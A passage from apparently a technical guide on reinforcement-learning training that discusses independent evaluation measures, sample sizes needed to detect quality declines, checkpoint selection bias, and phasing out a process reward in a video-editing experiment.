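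Detecting when quality peaks requires a measure that training doesn't reward, since the training score may still be rising at that point. The measure must also be precise enough to detect the decline. With 128 test responses and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. Distinguishing 35% from 30% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,400 independent responses per checkpoint.

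If the designer compares many checkpoints, the highest score will probably be partly luck. A second test set, used only for the chosen checkpoint, gives a fairer estimate of its quality.

When an extra reward causes the decline, withdrawing it may achieve more than stopping training. In the video-editing experiment, the outcome reward began to fall after update 30 with the fixed process reward. Stopping there would have avoided the later decline. With the faded process reward, training continued, and the outcome reward on training tasks averaged 0.394 over the last ten updates, compared with 0.356 for the outcome reward alone and 0.257 for the fixed process reward.

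The designer should save a checkpoint just before withdrawing the partial credit, then track success on an independent measure. If success drops because correct outputs are still too rare, the designer can return to that checkpoint and keep the partial credit for longer.
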